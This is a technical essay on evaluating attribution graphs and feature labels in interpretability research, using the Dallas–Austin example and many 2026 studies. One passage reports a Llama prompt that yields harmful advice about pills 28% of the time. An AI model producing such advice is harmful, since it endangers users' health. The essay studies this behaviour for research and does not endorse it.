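A direct effect passes from one feature to another through a single edge. A knock-on effect passes through at least one feature in between. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects. The edge from the Texas feature to the "say Austin" feature measures how much the vector written by Texas contributes to the input of "say Austin", with attention fixed. The experiment changes that vector and measures the same contribution, so the two are guaranteed to agree when the patch ends at the layer where "say Austin" reads its input.

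The analyst can test the graph by suppressing Texas and checking whether the model's later layers then make "Austin" less likely, as the graph predicts. The analyst learns almost nothing about the model from seeing only that the suppression weakens "say Austin".

This also limits what constrained patching can show about shortcuts. Suppose a CLT feature for "Dallas" writes to a late layer because the transcoder has collapsed a path through Texas into one step. If the patch includes that late layer, the experiment inserts or removes the shortcut's contribution directly, so the output will change whether or not the original model has such a shortcut. If the patch ends before the Texas step, the experiment can reveal how the model carries the information forward.

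Texas features can also affect the output directly, without going through "say Austin". An analyst can separate the two routes by suppressing Texas twice, once with later features free to respond and once with "say Austin" held at its original value. The difference between the two effects on the output is the part that passes through "say Austin".

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used a test of this kind to study whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead. They count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that fit it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an early representation of Austin might help produce "Austin", but it would not meet the condition for backward planning, because a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

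One of Hanna and Ameisen's prompts is "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an" if the model is going to say "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, the graph shows "accountant" features activating features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen picked out such planning features by a fixed rule, based on the words each feature promotes and the texts on which it is most active. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely on prompts that need it. On prompts the model got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. Both changes had little effect when the correct article was "a", the more common one.

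They then repeated the changes with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects remained. Removing the planning features did less damage than before, and strengthening them hurt as often as it helped. The planning features must act largely through other features, as the graph shows. This is much better evidence for the path than a drop in "an" alone would have been.

Removing randomly chosen features occasionally reduced performance, but strengthening them did not improve it. Hanna and Ameisen do not say they matched these controls to the planning features on influence, so the comparison mainly shows that the planning features matter more than ordinary active ones.

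The same framework can also produce a negative result. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. Testing only whether the rhyme feature produced the rhyme would have overstated how much the models planned.

### What the 0.72 correlation measures

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well influence in the graph predicts effects between features. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and recorded the activations of downstream features. The rank correlation between a source's influence on a target and the measured effect of removing the source was 0.72. Relatively few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

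That is a good result, but some of the agreement was nearly guaranteed. The researchers changed each feature's output at its own layer and the two after it, and held the MLP outputs in those three layers fixed, so a target up to three layers later could receive only the direct effect. If features were spread evenly over the 17 transcoder layers of the 18-layer research model, about a third of all source–target pairs would be that close (45 of 136 pairs of layers).

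Ameisen and colleagues do not report near and distant pairs separately, so the share of the 0.72 that comes from direct effects is unknown. That share is not simply a third. Influence includes indirect paths, which the patch blocks for nearby targets, and that would lower the correlation for those pairs. But nearby features probably tend to have both more influence and larger effects than distant ones, so mixing the two groups could produce a high correlation even if influence were a poor guide within each group.

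It would help to report the correlation separately for each number of edges in the strongest path, with knock-on effects measured beyond the end of the patch. A correlation of 0.7 for targets two or three edges away would strongly support the method. If it fell to 0.3, the graphs would still be useful for finding candidates, but a drawn path would be weak evidence about the model.

The correlation also doesn't test whether a graph has the signs of effects right. Influence is unsigned, so the researchers took the absolute value of each measured effect. A graph could score well even if it predicted that some features strengthen targets they actually weaken.

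### Errors grow with distance

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compared how their internal activations changed. One layer after the disturbance, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement got much worse over later layers.

These two numbers are consistent. If two changes have the same size and a cosine of 0.8, the squared difference between them is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times the squared size of either. So one layer later, the replacement model's response is roughly the right size but points about 37 degrees away from the original's. In later layers, the direction gradually becomes less accurate, while errors in size can become catastrophic, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect that fixed normalisation is partly responsible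 for the size errors, since the original model would rescale a disturbance that would grow in the replacement model.

A graph's predictions are therefore most reliable close to the change, where constrained patching tests them least. The replacement model is worst at predicting distant effects, which would be informative tests. The successful case studies are consistent with this, because they mostly changed whole groups of features and checked only the direction of the effects. Such a success supports the sign of a knock-on effect much better than it supports the edge's weight.

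### Choosing the layer and the strength

Some choices in the published experiments can also make a result look stronger. For each group in the acronym study, Ameisen and colleagues tried several end layers and reported the one at which suppression reduced the answer's score most. An analyst who does this for a claimed path should do it for the controls too, because the largest of ten effects will usually be above average even for an irrelevant feature. A better method is to choose the end layer from the graph before the experiment, or to show the results for every layer.

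The strength of the change raises a similar problem. Removing features often had too little effect on the answer, so the researchers commonly reversed them or went further. In the acronym example, reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear one. By the formula above, a factor of −5 subtracts six times the feature's original contribution. The weak effect at −1 was not surprising, because the "say _A" group contained a single feature and acted through "say DA_". But few features would look irrelevant if an analyst could keep strengthening the change until the answer was affected.

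A large factor may also put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. The response then shows how the model behaves under unusual conditions, which may differ from what it did on the prompt. The result at M = 0 is the most relevant to the original computation, and M = 0.5 is a gentler check. If an effect appears only at M = −5, the analyst should report it as an effect of strong steering.

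### A gradient can predict the sign

Before giving a graph credit for its predictions, it is worth asking whether something simpler would have made them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, predicted the effects of changing features using only the model's gradient. If an intervention adds Δ to the activations H, the predicted change in the output F, averaged over prompts, is

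α(Δ) = E[ Δ(H) · ∇F(H) ]

where ∇F is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each activation. It takes one backward pass per prompt. Across four pairs of models and sparse autoencoders, this method predicted the correct sign for 91–97% of single-feature removals that had any effect.

Predictions based on how features and outputs vary together were right in only 17–35% of those cases. The figure can fall below 50% without most predictions pointing the wrong way, because the comparison method used only the final token and so predicted no change for a feature that was never active there. In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that an association-based method ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised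 it to 0.403. The gradient-based predictions were close in both cases.

These results concern autoencoder features and their effects on the output, so the percentages don't transfer to attribution graphs. But they suggest that predicting the correct sign of a change in the output is a low standard. A gradient can do that without identifying intermediate features such as Texas or "say Austin". The graph's path is supported only if the graph also predicts which intermediate features change and what happens when the analyst holds one of them fixed.

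### A score for predictions

For the Dallas graph, a scoring sheet written in advance might look like this:

| Change | Prediction | What a correct prediction supports |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Texas | "say Austin" weakens | very little, since the effect is direct |
| Remove Texas | "Austin" loses 36–60% of its input | a causal role for Texas |
| Remove Texas, hold "say Austin" fixed | "Austin" changes much less | the route through "say Austin" |
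| Remove an equally influential feature unrelated to Texas | "Austin" weakens, but Texas stays the same | a specific role for Texas |

The analyst should fix the features, layers, factor and margin of error before running the model. The analyst should also test prompts that were not used to build the graph, such as questions about the state containing Houston or new wordings of the original question. Otherwise, the test may only confirm details of one sentence.

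Controls are needed because removing any influential feature may make the answer less likely. One simple score is

skill = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the fraction of correct predictions for the claimed features and c is the fraction of controls that show the same effect. If 90% of predictions are correct but 80% of influence-matched controls do the same, the skill is only 0.5. The number of predictions matters too: with 18 out of 20 correct, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate still runs from about 68% to 99%.

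The analyst should calculate the score separately for features near the pruning cut-off. At a node threshold of 0.8, these might be the features that enter between 0.75 and 0.85. If features just inside and just outside the graph have similar effects in the model, the cut has not separated important steps from unimportant ones. Pooling these features with the strongest ones would hide this.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives a large example of matched controls. Its program groups the features in a Gemma-2-2B graph by their responses to a few related prompts, then tests the groups by trying to swap one answer for another. For example, it suppresses the features for a Californian city, its state and the state capital, strengthens those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and checks whether the model outputs "Austin".

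They compared these swaps with two kinds of control. Random controls used the same number of features from the same layers. Influence-matched controls used the most influential features in the graphs, regardless of their labels, up to the same total influence.

| Type of question | Swaps tried | Labelled groups | Random features | Matched on influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
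| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

The labelled groups did worse on questions about company founders (41.7%) and painters (18.9%), but still beat random features (7.6% and 1.1%). The program was designed around the state capitals, so some drop on other subjects is to be expected.

Part of the advantage may come from the program's search. For each pair, it tried seven combinations of city, state and capital and kept the best. If a swap failed at the usual strength of 20, it searched for a better strength. The random controls had the same search. The influence-matched controls also had the search for strength, but they discard the labels that define the seven combinations, so they seem to have had fewer attempts. Fewer attempts can't explain the whole gap, because even seven independent attempts with a 4.2% chance each would succeed at least once only about 26% of the time.

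The swaps are good evidence that the labels pick out the right state, but weaker evidence for the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Some of the seven combinations strengthen features that directly promote "Austin", so their success is little evidence for the earlier steps. The influential controls may also include many features for capitals in general, which would not favour Austin over Sacramento. To test the path, one could count only swaps that change the state features and leave the model to compute the capital. Birardi and Paulo did not freeze attention or the later features, so their setup would suit that test well.

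In swaps from the other 49 states to Texas, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and groups that a person had labelled succeeded 38 times, a difference too small to mean much. The influence-matched control succeeded only 6 times, even with about 100 features. An analyst may therefore be able to run such tests on many graphs without grouping every feature by hand.

### When removing a feature changes nothing

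A failed prediction doesn't always refute the graph, because other features can make up for a missing one. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) found this in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* when they removed features one at a time.

They measure how two features work together by comparing what they recover jointly with what each recovers alone:

synergy(f, g) = R(f and g) − R(f) − R(g)

R is how much of the model's performance the features restore from a baseline. A positive value means the pair has a larger effect than the sum of the two features' separate effects, and a negative value means their effects overlap.

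One feature in Llama-3.2-1B responds to words beginning with J. It fell just below the cut-off when the researchers ranked features by individual importance alone. But it had a synergy of 0.156 with a feature for given names, apparently because an initial J strengthens the evidence that "Jacob" is a name. Its synergy with a feature for "Jacob" itself was −0.375, since both carry much of the same information. Including synergy in the ranking brought the J feature back into the circuit.

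The gain from this was modest. With 50 features on the Mary and John task, the divergence between the circuit's output and the model's fell from 1.33 to 1.22 for Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 for Gemma, roughly what the simpler ranking achieved with 75 features. The improved circuits still recovered only about a third of the model's preference for the right name. This result supports testing weak features in combination, especially near the cut-off, but it doesn't show that small circuits are nearly complete.

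For an attribution graph, the analyst should therefore predict the effect of removing each Texas feature alone and of removing all of them together. If only the joint removal has an effect, that supports the Texas step, although no individual feature is necessary. The analyst should choose the group in advance and compare it with control groups of the same size, because adding features until the answer changes would eventually work for almost any claim.

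### When removals cancel out

A small circuit can also look better than it is because the effects of the omitted parts cancel out. Suppose the Texas path adds 3 to the score of "Austin", while omitted feature A adds 2 and omitted feature B subtracts 2. The full score is 3. Removing everything outside the Texas path also gives 3, a perfect match, but removing only A gives 1 and removing only B gives 5.

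This is more likely when a program searches for the smallest circuit that preserves the output, because the search can favour sets of removals whose effects happen to cancel out. Attribution graph pruning ranks features by influence and doesn't optimise for matching the output. But an analyst would reintroduce the problem by testing many versions of a supernode diagram and publishing the one with the best score.

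To detect cancellation, the analyst can remove random subsets of the omitted features and measure the average absolute error instead of the average score. Over the four possible subsets in the example, the average score is still 3, but the average absolute error is 1. Using the same random subset for a whole batch of prompts also makes prompt-specific effects less likely to determine the result. The completeness score gives an earlier warning because it uses absolute values. In the example, the kept path supplies only 3 of the 7 units of input to "Austin", or 0.43.

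### Predicting the model's mistakes

Most tests use prompts that the model answers correctly, so a circuit can pass them by solving the task, even if it doesn't describe how the model solves it. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits of attention heads and edges also reproduce a model's errors. On the Mary and John task with GPT-2 small, using mean ablation, four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right but reproduced only 11.4–41.7% of its errors.

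An overall score hides this because the errors are so rare. GPT-2 made 225 errors on a later set of 26,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would have agreed with the model on 99.1% of those prompts without explaining any of the model's errors.

The original hand-built circuit reproduced 14.2% of the model's errors. Restoring attention heads it had left out, each at particular token positions, raised that share to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. The larger circuit matched the model on about 137 more errors and about 106 fewer correct answers, so overall agreement barely changed. The two circuits would look almost equally good by the usual measure, although only the larger one describes much of why the model fails.

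Some of the gap arises because the model's errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. On a multiple-choice science test, one Llama circuit matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. But when Zhang and colleagues selected correct answers that were equally close calls, the circuit matched only 46.7% of them, so it did no worse on errors than on comparable correct answers. On the Mary and John task, the gap remained after the same adjustment, so close calls can't fully explain it there.

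When there are only two names to choose from, simply biasing the circuit towards the wrong one will also reproduce more of the model's errors. In one experiment, such a bias did at least as well as replacing the removed parts with activations from prompts the model had got wrong. The restored heads are more convincing because they did better than both a biased control and random additions of comparable size.

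No comparable figures exist for attribution graphs, but the test would be easy to adapt. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Chicago" when asked for the capital of the state containing Chicago. A graph might attribute this to a shortcut that repeats the city in the prompt. The analyst would predict that weakening the shortcut changes the answer to "Springfield", while weakening equally influential features does not. The analyst would then have to show that the same shortcut causes the error for other cities, and that weakening it leaves most correct answers unchanged.

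### When the better circuit gets the lower score

A good circuit can score lower than a worse one if the test changes too much of the model. Testing a circuit usually means replacing every signal outside it, so the remaining parts receive inputs they would not normally receive. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined how often this leads to the wrong choice between two circuits of equal size. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score is worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

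Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the score misranked 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. To rule out the search methods as the cause, the researchers also made circuits by editing known ones. For edited circuits on the task of choosing a later year, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs when they replaced the removed signals with signals from other prompts, but 53.4% when they used zeros. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the better-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on new prompts.

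Some of the reversals are too small to matter. Each test used 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals, so a task with one answer per prompt produced 300 answers. When the known Mary and John circuit was one of the pair and the replacements came from other prompts, the average loss in misranked pairs was 0.33 percentage points, or one answer in 300. Reversals of at least five points are harder to dismiss as noise, and there were 333 of them among edited circuits for the ordinary language models.

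Geng and colleagues then restored selected signals from the intact model and corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 cases. They had chosen cases where the misranking was persistent, so the 96% rate can't be generalized to all misranked pairs. The corrections do show that altered inputs contribute to the misranking. Their standard for the better circuit is also limited, because they measured performance on new prompts with the rest of the model still ablated.

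Someone comparing Dallas graphs from two transcoders could make the same mistake by keeping the graph that best preserves "Austin" when everything outside it is removed. Changing only the Texas features leaves far more of the model's normal computation intact. If the effect of that change passes through "say Austin" in one graph but reaches the output directly in the other, holding "say Austin" fixed can distinguish them, provided the change to the Texas features is no stronger than necessary.

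## Scoring the written explanation

Interventions test what features do, but most readers see only the labels and an analyst's paragraph about them. These descriptions can be wrong even if the features affect the model's output. If removing a group of features makes "Austin" less likely, the group contributes to that answer. But it might respond to Texas, to southern states or to any American place name, and the intervention could succeed in all three cases.

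### Predicting from a description

The usual test of a description uses two language models. The explainer receives texts marked to show where a feature was active, and writes a description of the feature. The simulator receives only that description and some texts, and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023 for single neurons.

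Researchers can score a feature's effects in the same way. The simulator is given a prompt and some candidate next words, and predicts how much the feature raises or lowers each word's logit. This is useful because a feature's activations may reveal little about its effects. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on "on" and certain verbs, but whose main effect is to produce phrases such as "based on".

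The score depends heavily on the test texts. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on "Texas" and 0 on everything else, and the explainer labels it "a US state". If the test consists of "Texas" twice and eight unrelated words such as "river", the simulator predicts every activation correctly and the label scores 1. The table shows the effect of replacing four of the unrelated words with other states.

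| Test words | Number | Measured | Predicted from "a US state" | Predicted from "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| other states | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| unrelated words | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation for "a US state" falls to 0.41, while the label "Texas" still scores 1. Ordinary text contains few such close alternatives, so a random sample would rarely show that the first label is too broad. The difference matters in the Dallas graph because a feature that responds equally to every state can't explain why the model chose Austin over Oklahoma City.

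A label can also be too narrow, which affects different scores than being too broad does. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared descriptions based on activating texts, which tended to be too general, with lists of tokens confirmed to activate the feature. The token lists generally did better on tests in which a language model wrote new texts from the description and the researchers checked whether the feature responded. But they did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature is active mainly on texts that fit the description. A broad label such as "a US state" can do well on purity because it covers everything the feature responds to.

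### Scoring groups by inputs and outputs

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) score descriptions of whole supernodes. They build their graphs from a model's own MLP neurons, so they need no transcoder. For each neuron, they compute how much each prompt token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to the logit of each likely next word.

They group neurons that are alike in both respects. If a is the similarity of two neurons' inputs and b the similarity of their output effects, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity is

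similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Two neurons with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 have a similarity of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If two neurons have opposite effects, their similarity is zero, which helps to separate neurons that promote "Austin" from those that suppress it. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs under K-means, a standard clustering method.

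The groups still overlap a good deal. Their silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.19, so a small change to the graph might move neurons from one group to another. The researchers also chose the number of groups by hand.

The descriptions were tested separately from the grouping, using eight groups that people had selected for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. An expert and a language model each described every group, and a simulator scored both sets of descriptions.

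| What the simulator predicted | Human description | Language model, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions from prompt tokens | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Effects on output words | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison favours the language model because it had 20 attempts per group, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. The best of 20 normally distributed scores is, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation of 0.09 between attempts would be enough to produce the whole gap in the second row. Some of that gain would be real, since some descriptions are better than others, but the researchers appear to have selected and scored descriptions on the same prompts. They could check how much of the gain is real by scoring the selected descriptions on new prompts.

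The scores also apply to longer descriptions, not to the labels in the diagram. Another language model makes the labels by shortening the winning descriptions to a few words, usually with example texts to help it. The label "Dallas Texas", for example, comes partly from a much broader description about "mentions of specific locations including cities". Labels for the same group number also differ between two tables in the paper. Group 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one and "state tokens" in the other, probably because the shortening model ran twice.

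Some labels would have helped a reader predict the effects of an intervention. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Other labels would have misled the reader, such as "Sacramento S-capitals" in Qwen3 32B. Removing that group left "Austin" at 1.0% on the Dallas question, while removing most other groups left it above 99%. Arora and colleagues describe the group in their text as a broad one for capitals, but a reader could not tell that from the label.

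In another experiment, removing either of two groups had the opposite effect to the one its label implied. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that Llama answers with harmful advice about pills 28% of the time. Removing a group labelled "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful advice more common, but the rate fell to 0%. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" should have made it less common, but the rate rose to 56%. These labels may correctly describe the groups' measured contributions to the next word and still be a poor guide to what the groups do over a whole answer.

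### Letting a language model form the groups

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. GPT-5 mini describes each transcoder feature from five activating texts and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features by their descriptions, assigns the rest in batches and revises the groups. Annotating a graph costs about 5 cents for 40–80 features and about 60 cents for 585, while a researcher would take one to two hours.

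They compared the result with 15 graphs that people had annotated for *circuit-tracer*. In the feature test, a language model reads a supernode's description and picks which one of ten described features belongs to the supernode. In the text test, it picks which five of ten texts activate a member of the supernode.

| Groups | Features grouped per graph | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|
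| Human | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic groups are not meaningfully better than human ones on the text test. Their lead on the feature test is probably inflated, because GPT-5 mini formed the groups by comparing the descriptions the test uses. People may also group features by their connections, which the descriptions omit. The wrong options are also easy to rule out, because they come only from features outside every supernode. If a graph has one supernode for Texas and another for Oklahoma, the test never checks whether the Texas description fits the Texas features better than the Oklahoma ones.

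The results for addition show how little these scores can reveal about an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues had found that a model adds numbers by two parallel routes, one for the last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. In the graphs for about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of 1,885 automatic supernodes had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most named digits or symbols in the prompt, and a label such as "plus sign" can be accurate without explaining how the model adds. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the supernodes scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test.

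Patel and colleagues also tested 100 prompts like the Dallas one, about cities in US states and in other countries. GPT-5 mini produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature but GPT-5 mini didn't group it, and in the third, the graph contained no suitable feature.

They pruned these graphs at a strict node threshold of 0.4, so if the feature descriptions are right, 99 of the 100 graphs contain the intermediate step at any threshold of 0.4 or higher. This is good evidence that the step's presence isn't an artefact of the threshold with this transcoder, but it doesn't show that the paths through the step are equally stable.

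The 97% figure is less impressive as a test of the annotation. GPT-5 mini sees the prompt and the model's top three answers, and is instructed to preserve intermediate reasoning steps. It must also take names from the feature descriptions, but it can already infer Texas from "the state containing Dallas" in the prompt. Patel and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5 mini would name the right state from the prompt alone, but it would presumably do so nearly always.

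### Searching many graphs for surprises

Annotation is inexpensive enough that researchers can search for interesting mechanisms instead of choosing examples by hand. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, and GPT-5.4 rated each graph for properties such as a hidden intermediate concept or an unexpected mechanism. The researchers then reviewed the ten most promising graphs and presented two.

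This procedure can also select annotation errors, because a wrong label may make an ordinary graph look surprising. Suppose five of the 1,000 graphs contain a real hidden step and the rating model finds them all. If 2% of the other 995 contain a false step that the model accepts as real, it also flags about 20 of those, so only a fifth of the flagged graphs are real discoveries. Checking the labels against the features would remove some of the false discoveries, but it wouldn't show that the features affect the answer.

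One of the two published graphs is for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". Features for rivers are active although the sentence mentions no water, and in a longer sample the model goes on to name the Flathead River. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model is planning. But the river features could be a by-product of a familiar phrase, since "North Fork" often occurs in the names of rivers. To support the planning claim, researchers would have to show that suppressing the river features makes "Fork" less likely, and then repeat the result on new sentences that the screening did not select. Patel and colleagues treat such graphs as a source of hypotheses, which is reasonable.

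### How much the scores vary

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much description scores change when researchers make different but equally reasonable choices. They studied autoencoder features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the text collection, the random draw of activating texts, the explainer model and the wording of the description, while keeping the scoring model fixed.

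Their main measure is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Variance within features is how much a feature's score changes between conditions. An ICC near 1 means features keep their relative scores, and an ICC near 0 means a feature's score under one condition does not help predict its score under another. In the table, simulation is the explainer–simulator correlation, and detection tests whether a language model can tell activating texts from other texts. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then Apertus.

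| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| Random draw of texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

These two scores depend heavily on the choice of texts and hardly at all on the wording. Some variation between text collections is legitimate, since a feature for computer code should do badly on Wikipedia. Variation from the random draw is just noise, yet it accounted for 59% of the total variance in simulation scores on Pythia, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. A researcher who compares two dictionaries with one draw each could easily mistake a lucky sample for a better dictionary.

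The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four text collections, which hides changes in the ranking of individual features. An average over many supernodes, as in Patel and colleagues' comparison with human groups, is therefore more trustworthy than the score of one label in one graph.

Repeating the draw helps if the ICC is above zero. The reliability of an average over K draws is

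K · ICC / (1 + (K − 1) · ICC)

The detection ICC for Pythia is 0.18, so scores must be averaged over about 14 draws to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. For Apertus, the ICC is 0.07 and about 40 draws are needed. The ICC for simulation scores is so close to zero that even averaging many draws might not rank features usefully. Arora and colleagues score descriptions on the prompts of a specific task instead of random text, which may reduce this variation, but their scores still depend on which prompts they include.

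### Agents that test their own explanations

A language model can also run experiments instead of only reading descriptions. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small transformers that implement known programs, such as counting or sorting. The agents knew which attention heads and MLP layers formed each circuit and had to explain what those components did. An agent observed each component's activity, proposed a role for it and wrote code for an intervention to test the proposal. If the test failed, the agent tried another role.

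Four models chose the correct role from five categories for 67–79% of the components. That is well above the 44% they would have got by always choosing the most common category. Their free-text descriptions were worse, scoring 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1.

The agents usually had more trouble testing their initial ideas than coming up with them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6's code ran without errors 93% of the time, but its tests more often missed part of the proposed role. Newer models may well make fewer coding errors. When the testing stage was removed, the share of circuits whose overall task an agent identified fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

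An agent can also identify the task correctly without examining the transformer. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their prescribed sequence of steps. It identified the task 76.7% of the time, as often as their own system did with the same underlying language model. But it ran an intervention on only 15 of the circuits, and for four others it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the transformer. A correct summary is therefore weak evidence that its writer learned anything from the transformer's internals.

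Results on small transformers may not carry over to ordinary language models. On a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, human judges rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct, but only one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini had written the best descriptions in the main benchmark, but here it often described a signal that was correlated with the answer as a cause of it.

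### Scoring one explanation on several graphs

None of these studies scores an explanation written from one graph, unchanged, on other graphs. Patel and colleagues come closest. They varied how many features GPT-5 mini could group, and they annotated the 100 capital prompts again using MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. For a prompt about Burlington, a supernode for Vermont appeared with the transcoder but not with the neurons. But they made new supernodes each time, so the results show whether each graph can be annotated, not whether an existing explanation still fits.

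Their methods could be combined into a direct test of stability, which might work as follows:

1. An analyst writes labels and a paragraph from one graph, for example one pruned at 0.8, and doesn't change them afterwards.
2. For each new graph, a language model assigns every feature to one of the labels or to "none of these", using feature descriptions written without the prompt or the answer.
3. A simulator sees the prompt, the candidate answers and the written explanation, but no graph. It predicts which prompt words feed each labelled group, which answers the group promotes and what share of backward walks pass through it.
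4. The researchers compare these predictions with the measured values and report how much of the graph's influence falls under "none of these".

The last figure matters most when only the threshold changes. If the members of a group stay the same and the researchers measure their effects in the full graph, a different threshold can't change the score and can only add features that the explanation doesn't cover.

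Suppose an analyst writes that the model memorised "Austin", based on the invented Dallas graph that lost both Texas features when pruned at a threshold of 0.86. In the full graph, the analyst's three labels ("say Austin", the shortcut and "capital") cover 1.24 of the 1.6 units of influence, or 78%. The simulator would predict that no walks pass through Texas, but 36% do. In the other transcoder's graph, pruned at the same threshold, the labels omit Texas and cover 1.00 of 1.36 units, or 74%. The explanation fails in both cases, although it accurately described the graph the analyst saw.

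The scores need two baselines. The first shuffles the labels among the groups. If the score barely falls, it must come from something all the groups share, such as promoting the answer. This baseline is informative only if there are enough groups. Three labels have only six possible orders, so the correct order would rank first by chance one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for five labels.

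The other baseline is an explanation that a language model writes from the prompt and the answer alone. These invented scores show why it is needed:

| Graph | Written explanation | Labels shuffled | Prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Same transcoder, looser thresholds | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Retrained transcoder | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Here the explanation holds at other thresholds. With the retrained transcoder, it still beats shuffled labels but does worse than a guess by someone who never saw a graph, so its extra detail probably reflects the first checkpoint. For the real Dallas prompt, the guess would be hard to beat, because any capable language model can state that Dallas is in Texas. Addition, or questions that the model gets wrong, would make a better test, since the obvious account of how the model reached its answer is more likely to be mistaken.

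Before attributing a drop to a new transcoder, researchers should repeat the scoring on the original graph with several sets of feature descriptions, each based on a new sample of activating texts. A drop no larger than the differences between those repeats is not evidence of a checkpoint artefact. At 60 cents per graph, annotating 50 prompts with five checkpoints would cost about $150. Stricter node thresholds would not add to the cost, because they keep a subset of the features that the language model has already assigned.
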